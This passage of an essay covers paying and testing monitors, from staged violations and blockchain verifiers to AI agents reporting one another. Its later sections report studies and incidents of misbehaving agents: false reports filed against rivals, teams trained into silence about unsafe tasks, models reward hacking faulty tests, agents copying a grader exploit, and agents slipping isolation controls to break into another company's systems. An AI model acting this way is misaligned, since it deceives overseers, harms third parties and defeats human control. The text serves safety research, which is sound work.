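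Staged violations also let the enforcer estimate the number of hidden violations without relying on the monitor's word. If the monitor finds 16 of 20 staged violations, she probably finds about 80 per cent of real ones too, provided they are equally hard to spot. If she also reports 12 real violations, there were probably about 15.

Paying only for catches works if the monitor has to prove them. An earlier draft, *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010), starts with a monitor who can't prove what he reports. Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to count the till each night and tell her whether the money matches the bills. She has no time to check what he says. If she pays him for reporting a mismatch, he will report one every night without counting, and if she pays him the same whatever he says, he won't count either. In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes takes money from the till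 without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't.

Suppose counting costs Bob 0.3 and Ann takes money on 6 per cent of nights. If Bob guessed "mismatch" every night, he would be right 6 per cent of the time, and if he guessed "no mismatch", 94 per cent. To make counting at least as good for him as either guess, Ann must pay at least 0.3/0.06 = 5 for a correct report of a mismatch and 0.3/0.94 ≈ 0.32 for a correct report of no mismatch.

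Bob will report real thefts too, because he can't tell them from the ones Ann plants. If a waiter steals on 1 per cent of nights, Ann causes about six in seven mismatches. Bob then gets about 4.3 on average if he reports a mismatch and about 0.05 if he hides it.

### How far the payments must stretch

In Rahman's main example, the person being monitored stages the violation himself. Friday is supposed to work, and Robinson can check whether he does, at a cost of 1 to each of them. If Friday always worked, Robinson would have no reason to check, and Friday would then stop working. The owner therefore secretly tells Friday to be idle sometimes, and pays Robinson only when his report matches Friday's instruction.

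If Friday is idle one day in ten and Robinson checks one day in five, Robinson needs about 1.11 for correctly reporting work and 10 for correctly reporting idleness. Friday needs 5 each time Robinson confirms that he worked as instructed. If the owner wants idleness on only 1 per cent of days and checks on only 2 per cent, Robinson's payment for correctly reporting idleness rises to 100 and Friday's payment rises to 50. Under what Rahman calls virtual enforcement, the owner can get as close as he likes to constant work with no monitoring, but the payments must keep rising. A cap on payments therefore limits how rare the staged idleness can be.

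Rahman also asks whether someone must look for shortcuts that the tests miss. He argues that no one needs to if the shortcut produces the same reports as proper monitoring whatever the worker does, because it then catches the same violations. That condition is demanding. An inspector who learned that every test parcel came from the same depot could find all the tests and ignore everything else, so staged violations must closely resemble real ones.

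The contract's other weakness is that it depends on secrecy. Friday knows when he has been told to be idle and could tell Robinson, who would then collect his pay without looking. Rahman describes payments that give Friday no reason to reveal the instruction honestly, but concedes that Robinson could still buy the information from him. Ann avoids this problem by taking the money herself. Strulovici objects that Rahman's contract also lets the person in charge collude with the person being observed. For example, a manager who ran the tests could take a share of what a waiter stole and record the thefts as tests.

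### Monitors for the monitors

An enforcer might instead hire someone to check the monitor, and someone else to check that person. Strulovici shows why such a chain fails if its members can bribe one another. A violator who faces a fine of 40 will pay a monitor up to 40 to hide her proof, so her reward for reporting must be at least 40. But that reward tempts her to accuse people without investigating. If a second monitor exposes such accusations 80 per cent of the time, the penalty for making one must be at least 50 to outweigh the reward. She would then pay the second monitor up to 50 to stay silent, so his reward must be at least 50. By the same reasoning, the minimum reward is 62.5 for the third monitor and nearly 300 for the tenth.

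Strulovici proves that if investigations can fail and rewards have an upper limit, nobody in the chain of monitors investigates truthfully without taking bribes. The result assumes that neighbours in the chain can always strike a deal and that no monitor values honesty for its own sake. He concludes that institutions depend on some people behaving ethically. Staged violations don't need the growing rewards because the enforcer already knows the right answer, but they still require trust in whoever stages them.

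Organisations were using such tests well before Rahman's model. He cites the US Transportation Security Administration, which has superimposed images of bombs on airport X-ray screens and smuggled weapons past its own inspectors. When Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, asks workers to judge pictures, it mixes in some whose quality is already known. These examples show that staging such tests is practical, but they don't measure how much more carefully people look as a result.

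Some tests target possible violators instead of monitors. Police investigators in Oakland and New York dropped wallets containing marked money near patrol officers to see whether they would hand in the full amount. Suppose keeping a wallet brings an officer 10, nobody else would notice, and the penalty is 40. If a quarter of the wallets he comes across are tests, the expected penalty is 10, which equals his gain. Audits would need to cover the same share if no violation had a witness, but auditing a quarter of everything an officer does would cost far more than planting wallets. Lost wallets are uncommon, so a few planted ones can make up a quarter of those he finds.

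### Checking other people's computations

Computer scientists face the same problem with blockchains, which are shared records of transactions that many computers keep and check. Checking takes computing time, and participants who skip it usually lose nothing because nearly all transactions are valid. The 2015 paper *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer*, by Luu, Teutsch, Kulkarni and Saxena, argued that participants may have no reason to check others' work. This has become known as the verifier's dilemma, according to Truebit, the company Teutsch founded.

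Truebit's system lets people pay a "solver" to carry out a long computation, while "verifiers" check for mistakes. If solvers never made mistakes, verifiers would earn nothing. *Bootstrapping a stable computation token* (2019) describes the original remedy, called forced errors. The system occasionally rewards a solver for giving a wrong answer, so that verifiers have something to find. Part of each task's fee goes into a jackpot that pays verifiers who find these errors.

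Suppose checking costs 0.3 and one task in 1,000 contains a forced error. If there are no other errors, a lone verifier needs a jackpot of 300, which takes 0.3 from each task's fee. Forced errors can be much rarer than Ann's thefts, but the large prize creates a strong temptation to get it without checking. A solver who knows that an error is forced could tip off a friend, just as Friday could tip off Robinson.

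Verifiers might also claim a reward under several names, like the informers who reported pirated copies. *Bootstrapping a stable computation token* describes a similar remedy, in which the total reward halves with each additional verifier and is shared equally. With five verifiers, each receives an eightieth of what a lone verifier would, which discourages honest verifiers from checking a task that others are likely to check.

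In *Proof of Diligence*, Sheng, Rana and colleagues (2024) propose paying monitors for evidence that they looked, so the enforcer doesn't have to plant violations. They study optimistic rollups, which process transactions away from the main blockchain and post the results to it. A result stands unless somebody proves it wrong. The monitors, called watchtowers, must repeat the computation to check the result.

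Each watchtower combines a summary of all the intermediate steps with its own secret key to produce a number that looks random. If the number falls below a threshold, the watchtower wins a bounty. It can't work out the number without the steps, and it can't use another watchtower's number because the keys differ. If one number in 100 wins and checking costs 0.3, the bounty must be at least 30 to cover the cost of checking. Other watchtowers can challenge a false claim, and the watchtower that made it then loses a deposit.

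Watchtowers could still save effort if one of them did the computation and passed the steps to the rest. Sheng and colleagues find that this kind of collusion tends to prevail when their analysis allows for it. They respond with a form of leniency that lets any member of the group secretly expose the arrangement for a payment. They have run the system on an Ethereum test network with ten operators, which shows that it works technically, but not that operators would resist collusion if large sums were at stake.

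Few other kinds of monitoring leave such a trace. An employer can confirm that a night guard entered each room by making him read a different code from the wall of each one, but this doesn't show whether he noticed a broken window.

### Paying monitors in tokens

Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, design a system where software agents check each other's posts on a website. Fines are hard to collect there because an agent that owes one can leave and return under another name. The system instead charges one token for each post and lets agents earn tokens by finding posts that break the rules. Newcomers start with no tokens, so changing names doesn't help.

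Suppose a share b of posts break the rules by mistake. The system pays 1/b tokens for finding a violation, so a check earns one token on average, which is the price of a post. If b = 0.2, finding a violation pays 5 tokens. The system takes these tokens from other agents chosen at random and gives the poster's token to a random agent, so the total number of tokens stays constant. If there were too many tokens, nobody would need to monitor, and if there were too few, agents often couldn't afford to post.

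Each agent volunteers to check posts whenever it holds fewer than a certain number of tokens. Alechina and colleagues prove that if there are enough agents and they care enough about the future, none can gain more than a tiny amount by behaving differently. The system then checks every post and removes every violation before it appears. Monitoring can be perfect because mistakes keep happening, so monitors always have violations to find. But in another equilibrium, nobody volunteers and every post goes through.

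Perfect enforcement is impossible when agents break the rules on purpose. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016) prove this in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, using the circular argument from the inspection game. If monitors caught every violation, nobody would attempt one. Monitors would then claim to have checked without doing so, and violations would be worthwhile again.

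The designer can still choose how many violations to tolerate. Suppose a lawful post is worth 1 to its author, and a forbidden one is worth 2 if it appears and nothing if a monitor catches it. Suppose also that the designer will accept forbidden posts in 5 per cent of cases. Checking half of all posts leaves authors indifferent between the two kinds, and paying 20 tokens per find gives monitors an average of one token per check. If forbidden posts rise to 10 per cent, the system checks 75 per cent of posts, and if they fall to 4 per cent, it checks 37.5 per cent. These adjustments bring the share of forbidden posts back to 5 per cent. Half of those forbidden posts appear on the site, so 2.5 per cent of all submissions are published violations.

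The designer can make the tolerated share as small as they like by paying more per find, but the system has to encourage violations if they become too rare. Staged violations could replace the encouraged ones, and nothing forbidden would be published.

Alechina and colleagues also simulated how tokens spread among agents. In their main setting, agents held two tokens on average, volunteered when they had fewer than five, and broke the rules by mistake in 20 per cent of posts. With 1,000 agents or more, the shares of agents holding each number of tokens stayed very close to the predicted values over a million rounds. With 100 agents, the largest deviation was about ten times as large, which the researchers still consider tolerable. Even from an extreme starting point, the system settled after about five rounds per agent. Because the simulated agents followed the volunteering rule automatically,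 the simulations show that the supply of tokens is stable but don't test whether agents would choose to monitor.

A group of agents could also volunteer as monitors to approve each other's forbidden posts. The system picks monitors at random, so if 20 of 1,000 agents collude, the monitor is a fellow member about 2 per cent of the time. If three monitors must agree, the chance that all three are members falls to less than one in 100,000.

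### When a violation is a matter of judgement

The token system assumes that a monitor who finds a violation can easily prove it. But on Wikipedia, editors may honestly disagree about whether an article is balanced. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, replace the single monitor with a committee and add peer prediction, which pays each member according to whether the others agree with them.

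A member who disagrees with the committee loses a token. A member who agrees with it earns nothing if the post is approved and about (1 − b)/b tokens if it is rejected. With b = 0.2 and very few mistakes, that reward is about 4 tokens. On average, a member who always approves without looking then loses 0.2 tokens per post, one who always rejects roughly breaks even, and an honest member earns about 0.8.

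If the members of a committee of ten are honest but each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the committee approves only about 0.015 per cent of bad posts. It rejects about 0.16 per cent of good ones, because a tie counts as a rejection. Ten checks may cost more than the post is worth, so Alechina and colleagues suggest starting with five members and adding five more only if fewer than four agree. This cuts the average to about 5.4 checks but raises the share of bad posts approved to about 0.06 per cent.

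Unlike the earlier token system, this one has an equilibrium without deliberate violations, even though it checks every post. Authors still make honest mistakes, so the committee has something to find. But there are also equilibria in which everyone approves every post or everyone rejects every post. Alechina and colleagues expect honest monitoring to prevail because they assume most members want the rules enforced. That is plausible for Wikipedia, but the payments don't guarantee that motive.

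### What staging and surveillance cost

Staging a violation can cause some of the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Friday produces nothing on days he is idle, and a test weapon that an inspector misses has to be recovered before it reaches an aircraft. Rahman suggests replacing the violation with something harmless that only an attentive monitor would notice, such as Friday changing the colour of his socks. This causes almost no loss, but it tests whether Robinson is watching, not whether he would recognise idleness.

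Frequent tests can also make real alarms seem less urgent. If 6 per cent of the cases a monitor checks are staged violations and 0.1 per cent are real ones, about 98 per cent of the violations she finds are tests. She will still report the real ones, but her colleagues may be slow to act on them. An enforcer can reduce this risk by disclosing each test as soon as she reports it. Prompt disclosure also protects innocent people. When Bob finds money missing, the waiter is under suspicion until Ann admits that she took it.

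A test aimed at possible violators raises a different objection, because it may tempt someone who would otherwise have done nothing wrong. An officer who keeps a planted wallet might never have found a real one. A more tempting test also shows less about how he behaves on an ordinary day.

Audits mostly burden people who obey the rule. Suppose each audit imposes a burden of 0.5 on the person audited, in time and lost privacy, in addition to the inspector's 0.3. Auditing 107 of every 1,000 acts then imposes a total burden of about 86. If each violation does harm of 15, the audits are worthwhile only if they prevent at least six violations per 1,000 acts. The enforcer might do better to accept some unwitnessed violations of a rule that few people want to break.

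Permanent surveillance, such as cameras, raises w instead of a. If cameras recorded half of the violations that nobody now sees, w would rise from 0.2 to 0.6 and the expected fine to 19.2, provided that someone watched all the footage and reported what it showed. Cameras also record everyone's lawful behaviour, including conversations in which a worker might confide a complaint to a colleague. The person watching the screens has the same reason as any other monitor to stop watching closely when nothing happens.

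## AI agents as witnesses

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Developers now run hundreds of agents at once, and human monitors can't read everything the agents write to one another. The agents read each other's messages and files as part of their work, so they can witness violations that no human has time to look for. Researchers have begun to test whether agents report these violations and whether their reports are true.

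### Reports against competitors

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, placed agents in three simulated environments. In the first, up to 64 agents advertised products on a social network and competed for votes from simulated users. In the second, up to 64 chatbots competed in pairs. Both chatbots in a pair answered the same request, and the one that users preferred won the round. In the third, up to 20 fishing companies shared a lake whose fish stock could collapse if they caught too much. Each environment had rules adapted from real ones, such as Meta's advertising standards, and agents could report one another for breaking them. An agent that the platform removed earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

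Half the agents in each simulation were bad. Ye and Steinhardt created some of them by training a model further on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. They created others by instructing a model to win at all costs, and in some versions also hinted or said outright that it should misuse the reporting system. They created the good agents by training a model further on good advice and secure code, or by giving it friendly instructions.

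At first, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. In the advertising and chatbot environments, the retrained bad agents filed many false reports, and the platform removed law-abiding agents almost as fast as violators. Nobody had trained these agents to misuse reports, but doubling the amount of bad training material led them to file more false reports. In the fishing environment, most of their reports were true.

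Ye and Steinhardt attribute this difference to what each agent gains from a removal. An advertiser benefits if any competitor disappears, honest or not, whereas a fishing company benefits most if the platform removes a company that overfishes. Removing a rival therefore works like the reward R in the earlier examples, and in the first two environments a false accusation earned this reward as easily as a true one. Agents instructed to win at all costs accused others less selectively. In the fishing environment, they accused so many that most agents were gone within three rounds.

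### Five ways to treat a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms:

1. Naive removes every agent that somebody reports.
2. Checked has a small language model examine each report, and removes the accused only if this model is confident that a violation took place.
3. Backfire does the same, but also removes the reporter if the model rejects the report.
4. RepVote gives each agent a reputation based on its past reports. It adds up the reputations of the agents that report the same target, and checks the accusation only when the total reaches 2/3, which is a newcomer's reputation.
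5. EscRepVote works like RepVote, but each false report damages an agent's reputation more than the one before.

If the platform has upheld v of an agent's reports and rejected f, the agent's reputation under EscRepVote is

$$\rho = \frac{2+v}{3+v+3\,(1+2+\dots+f)}.$$

Under RepVote, the last term in the denominator is f. The next table shows how quickly an agent with no true reports loses reputation under each formula, and how many true reports it would need to get back to 2/3.

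| False reports | Reputation, RepVote | Reputation, EscRepVote | True reports to recover, RepVote | True reports to recover, EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 6 | 36 |

Under RepVote, an agent can lie indefinitely as long as it files two true reports for every false one. Out of 300 reports, it could file 100 false ones without its reputation falling below a newcomer's. Under EscRepVote, it could file only 9.

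The heavier penalty also affects honest agents that make mistakes. If an agent's first report is wrong, its reputation drops to 1/3, and the platform won't check its next accusation until further reports against the same target bring the total to 2/3. That could be a problem when a violation has only one witness.

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by tracking the shares of violators and of law-abiding agents that it removed over the rounds. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. The table gives the results for four of the twelve combinations of environment and bad agent.

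| Mechanism | Advertising, retrained agents | Chatbots, retrained agents | Fishing, retrained agents | Chatbots, agents told to misuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 |

Backfire was the best of the five in five combinations, but it also received the lowest score, 0.72. It does well when bad agents constantly file false reports, because each one gives the platform grounds to remove its author. All five wins came against agents whose instructions encouraged them to misuse reports. It does badly when honest agents or the model that checks the reports make mistakes, because it then removes honest agents too. Automatic penalties for rejected reports had the same weakness in the earlier examples with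 human witnesses.

EscRepVote never removes an agent for a false report, and it came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, so it is the safer choice for an enforcer who doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect. Small differences in the scores mean little, though. When Ye and Steinhardt varied the size of the penalty in a smaller follow-up, one score went from 4.43 to 3.13, then to 6.61, then to 3.64, which they attributed to chance.

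All five mechanisms depend on agents choosing to report. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that such reports are sparse and that many violations may never be reported, a problem they leave to future work. They suggest requiring each agent to review a randomly chosen agent every few rounds to stay on the platform, or paying small bonuses for reports that prove accurate. They warn that each idea would create its own opportunities for abuse. An agent required to review others could approve everything without looking. A bonus would have to be large enough to attract true reports but too small to attract false ones, and that range is narrow if the model that checks reports is easy to fool.

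### Why agents trained together stay silent

*Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) studies agents that learn from a shared reward. The team earns a reward for every task it completes, safe or not, so an agent that stops an unsafe task by reporting it reduces the team's reward. An auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent about unsafe work.

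Suppose the team's unsafe tasks are worth B in total, and each task has k witnesses, any one of which can stop it. All the agents share one policy, the learned rule that determines how likely they are to take each action. Each agent therefore stays silent with the same probability p, independently of the others. A task is completed only if all k witnesses stay silent, which happens with probability pᵏ. If every agent stays silent, the team expects to pay fines of D, and if each does so with probability p, it expects to pay Dp. Its expected reward is therefore

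$$J(p) = Bp^k - Dp.$$

Casheekar and Tangirala illustrate this with B = 1, D = 1.5 and k = 4.

| Chance that each agent stays silent (p) | Value of completed tasks | Expected fines | Team's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 1.35 | −0.69 |
| 0.72 | 0.27 | 1.08 | −0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The team does best if every agent reports. But training changes p in small steps, each in the direction that raises the reward, and a silent team is at the top of a small hill. If p falls from 1 to 0.99, all four witnesses of each task become slightly more likely to stop it. The team loses almost 0.04 in completed tasks and saves only 0.015 in fines, so training pushes it back towards silence. The bottom of the valley is at

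$$p^* = \left(\frac{D}{kB}\right)^{1/(k-1)} = 0.375^{1/3} \approx 0.72.$$

A team learns to stay silent if its initial chance of silence is above this level, and to report if it is below. Expected fines above 1 are enough to make reporting the best policy, but they would have to be at least kB, which is 4, for teams to learn to report regardless of where they start. Adding witnesses makes a violation easier to stop but also makes it harder for a team to unlearn silence.

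In the volunteer's dilemma, each witness hopes that somebody else will bear the burden of reporting. But these agents share every burden, and they would all gain if they all started reporting together. They can stay silent without communicating, so blocking their messages wouldn't help.

Training the witnesses separately can help if the auditor chooses carefully whom to audit. Suppose each of a task's four witnesses has its own policy, and the auditor divides the same expected fines of 1.5 so that the first faces 1.2 and the others 0.1 each. The first agent's silence can earn the team at most 1, so it learns to report regardless of what the others do. Once it reports, the unsafe tasks stop, so the others gain nothing from silence and an expected fine of 0.1 is enough to make them report too. If the auditor divided the fines equally, each agent would face 0.375 and would stay silent as long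 as the other three did.

The auditor in this model fines a silent agent even if another witness has already stopped the task. In an example with two witnesses, Casheekar and Tangirala find that fining agents only when an unsafe task is completed removes the hill without changing the total fine.

### How well audits worked

Casheekar and Tangirala tested these predictions on small neural networks, which are far simpler than language models. Each team had 64 agents and 128 tasks. The agents had already learned to stay silent, reporting only about once in 80,000 decisions. Audits then began, and training continued. A team counted as recovered if it completed fewer than 1 per cent of unsafe tasks and at least 90 per cent of legitimate ones. The audit budget was the same in every row of the table.

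| How the agents were trained | Unsafe tasks completed | Teams that recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses of the same task in separate networks | 51.2% | 9 of 48 |
| Groups of the same sizes, with agents assigned at random | 84.8% | 0 of 48 |
| One network for all agents | 99.99% | 0 of 48 |
| One network, with all agents taking the same action | Under 0.01% | 48 of 48 |

Separating the witnesses cut the share of unsafe tasks completed by about 34 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 21 to 45), but most teams still didn't recover. Part of this advantage came from an audit plan designed for the separated groups. Giving the random groups their own plan narrowed the gap to 26 points, and then doubling both budgets narrowed it to about 5 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

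In a second set of experiments, Casheekar and Tangirala kept the witnesses separate and the budget fixed, and varied only whom the auditor checked. Teams completed 99.98 per cent of unsafe tasks when the auditor spread audits evenly, and 57.4 per cent when the auditor concentrated them so that one group would learn to report first, as in the example above. Even with concentrated audits, only 22 of 192 teams recovered.

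Recovery rates were low partly because a team can learn the value of a report only if an agent happens to make one. At the start, a typical batch of training data had an 82 per cent chance of containing no reports of unsafe tasks. Training four times as long increased recoveries from 8 to 14 in a subset of 24 runs. In the main experiment, an audit budget eight times as large increased recoveries from 9 to 44 out of 48.

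The 48 teams that all recovered used a single random draw to decide what every agent did. A task is then completed with probability p instead of pᵏ, so the reward in the example becomes −0.5p, which rises steadily as silence becomes less likely. But this means that either all the agents report or none do. That did no harm in the experiment, because the tasks a team faced at any one time were either all unsafe or all legitimate. With a mixture, the agents would have to stop the legitimate tasks along with the unsafe ones. The auditor in the experiment also knew which tasks were unsafe, which a real auditor often wouldn't.

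### A complaint procedure in a marketplace

Agents that trade with one another can be victims as well as bystanders. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market with 18 language-model agents, each instructed to care only about its own gains. Each agent could produce one of three goods but needed the other two, so it had to trade. An agent that received an offer could take the goods and deliver nothing in return. The simulation ran for 200 rounds. Starting at round 51, Ng and Shen added three waves of agents that always cheated, 16 in total.

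One of the eight arrangements tested let victims file complaints. The victim paid a fee of 1, and an adjudicator checked the complaint against the public record of trades. If the complaint was valid, the cheater paid 5 and the victim received 3. If it was false or invalid, the complainant paid a further 2. A successful complaint therefore gained the victim 2 and a failed one cost 3, so complaining was worthwhile on average if the chance of success was above 60 per cent. Because every trade was on record, an honest victim should have had a much better chance than that. The compensation also exceeded the fee, as Milgrom and colleagues' model of the medieval fairs requires.

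Nevertheless, the complaint procedure came seventh. With it, honest agents earned an average of 852 over the whole run, compared with 1,209 when they could only talk to one another. The best arrangement, at 1,556, was a neutral mediator that carried out both sides of a trade so that neither side could cheat.

Ng and Shen conclude that the fee and the fine for false complaints deterred victims from complaining, so cheaters rarely faced a penalty, but this can't be the whole explanation. If victims simply ignored the procedure, traders who had it should have done about as well as traders who didn't. Yet the traders who had it were already far behind in the first 50 rounds, at 206 against 318, before any of the added cheaters arrived. The possibility of complaints may have made agents trade less, or the difference may be due to chance, because Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once. The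 result is weak evidence against complaint fees.

### A channel for reporting faults

Other experiments test whether a model will report a problem that tempts it to break a rule itself. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models programming problems with faulty automatic tests, some of which rejected correct answers. A model could cheat by copying in the expected answers or altering the tests. In some runs, it also had a tool for reporting a fault to an independent authority, a written policy against cheating, or both. Gomez ran each version 360 times.

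| What the model had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither the tool nor the policy | 23.6% |
| One sentence against cheating in its instructions | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models never cheated, and the models solved about as many problems as before. But Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more often with either one alone than with neither. In an earlier study by Gomez, a similar channel reduced harmful actions from 39 to 1 per cent across ten models in a scenario that tempted them to commit blackmail.

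The models received no reward for reporting. Of their reports, 99.4 per cent correctly identified a fault, compared with 85.8 per cent of the concerns that Gomez found by monitoring their visible reasoning. But every problem in the runs with a reporting tool had a faulty test, so the 99.4 per cent doesn't show how often models would report a sound one. The reports also accused nobody. A model that reports a broken test betrays no colleague and faces no retaliation, so its cost of reporting, c, is close to zero.

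### Two large groups of agents

Google DeepMind, an AI company, unintentionally tested whether agents report one another unprompted. According to Clark, in *Import AI 472*, its researchers asked 100 agents to prove 71 mathematical statements and told them not to cheat. One agent exploited a flaw in the automatic grader, and others soon copied it. Nine agents cheated readily, 5 cheated after first refusing, 24 objected, and 62 never noticed. Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheating, 24 opposed it, although nobody had asked or paid them to.

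Some of them warned other agents, and some filed complaints through a channel they thought went to the organisers. Nobody monitored it during the run, and the researchers read the complaints only afterwards, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The objectors could not remove a fraudulent proof or penalise its author. The cheating had plenty of witnesses and reports, but a report had no chance of leading to a sanction, so the expected penalty was zero. Some of the agents that changed sides had noticed this, and one reasoned that the warning against cheating seemed to be a bluff.

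The second group formed in July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI. According to OpenAI, its agents got around controls that should have isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with help from the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and agents often recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

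Casheekar and Tangirala note that METR found no agent that tried to alert humans, although some declined to take part. METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and relied heavily on AI tools that it describes as often unreliable, so it could have missed an isolated warning, but probably not a common pattern of them. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

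The two groups differed in what their members stood to lose. At Google DeepMind, the first agent to submit an accepted proof got credit for the problem, so every fraudulent proof took a problem away from the honest agents. The objectors were therefore victims as well as bystanders. The agents in the OpenAI tests were more like accomplices, because they mostly shared the aim of learning how to get a passing score on tasks that many of them believed to be impossible.

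They may also have lacked an acceptable way to give up. According to Gomez, OpenAI's review listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among four patterns that contributed to the incident. But the two groups also used different models and worked on different tasks, so comparing them can't show why agents protested in one group but not the other.

### What a reward means to a trained model

A person can spend money paid for a report, and can take it into account when deciding whether to speak. A language model has no use for money. During training, a reward is a number that the training program uses to make high-scoring actions more likely. After training, a reward is only something the model reads about, such as points in a simulated market, and it affects the model's behaviour only if the model tries to earn it.

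In training, a reward can have much the same effect as a wage, because behaviour that earns more tends to become more common. The earlier calculations therefore still help predict which behaviour training will favour in the long run. But while a clerk who would lose 4 by reporting can accept a reward of 5 the first time she hears of it, a model in training has to make some reports by chance before the reward can have any effect, and Casheekar and Tangirala's silent teams hardly ever did. A group of people could also see that everyone would gain by switching to reporting and agree to switch, whereas training that proceeds in small steps may never reach that outcome. Reporting must therefore bring a higher reward than silence overall, and reporting slightly more often than the model already does must also raise the reward.

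Rewards have even less predictable effects when a model only reads about them. Ye and Steinhardt note that mechanism design often assumes fixed preferences, while training and instructions shape a language model's behaviour and can change it in unexpected ways. In their advertising and chatbot environments, good and bad agents had the same opportunity to gain by lying, but the bad agents lied far more. An enforcer therefore can't predict from the payments alone which agents will lie. Ng and Shen's traders made little use of complaints that should have benefited them, and the objectors at Google DeepMind complained without being rewarded for it.

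In the OpenAI incident, METR found agents that risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others, and some described this in their reasoning as helping their peers. A bonus for informing on the group would have had to outweigh that tendency. It is hard to say how large the bonus would need to be, because these agents were already willing to risk the task success that the tests were supposed to reward.

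Developers can also reward reports during training, hoping that the habit will last. OpenAI has proposed rewarding agents that identify a broken task and stop safely, according to Gomez, who did not test the idea. Casheekar and Tangirala describe an existing method in which a model earns a separate reward for honestly confessing to misbehaviour and keeps whatever its main answer earned. Like a witness given full immunity and a bonus, the model has no reason to hide a violation. The developer still has to discourage violations by other means, because this method does not.

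Rewarding a model for reports during training can also teach it to make false ones. If the grader accepted enough false reports, training would favour them along with true ones, even if the model never intended to deceive anyone. The developer would need to penalise rejected reports or check reports more accurately, as an enforcer would with paid witnesses.
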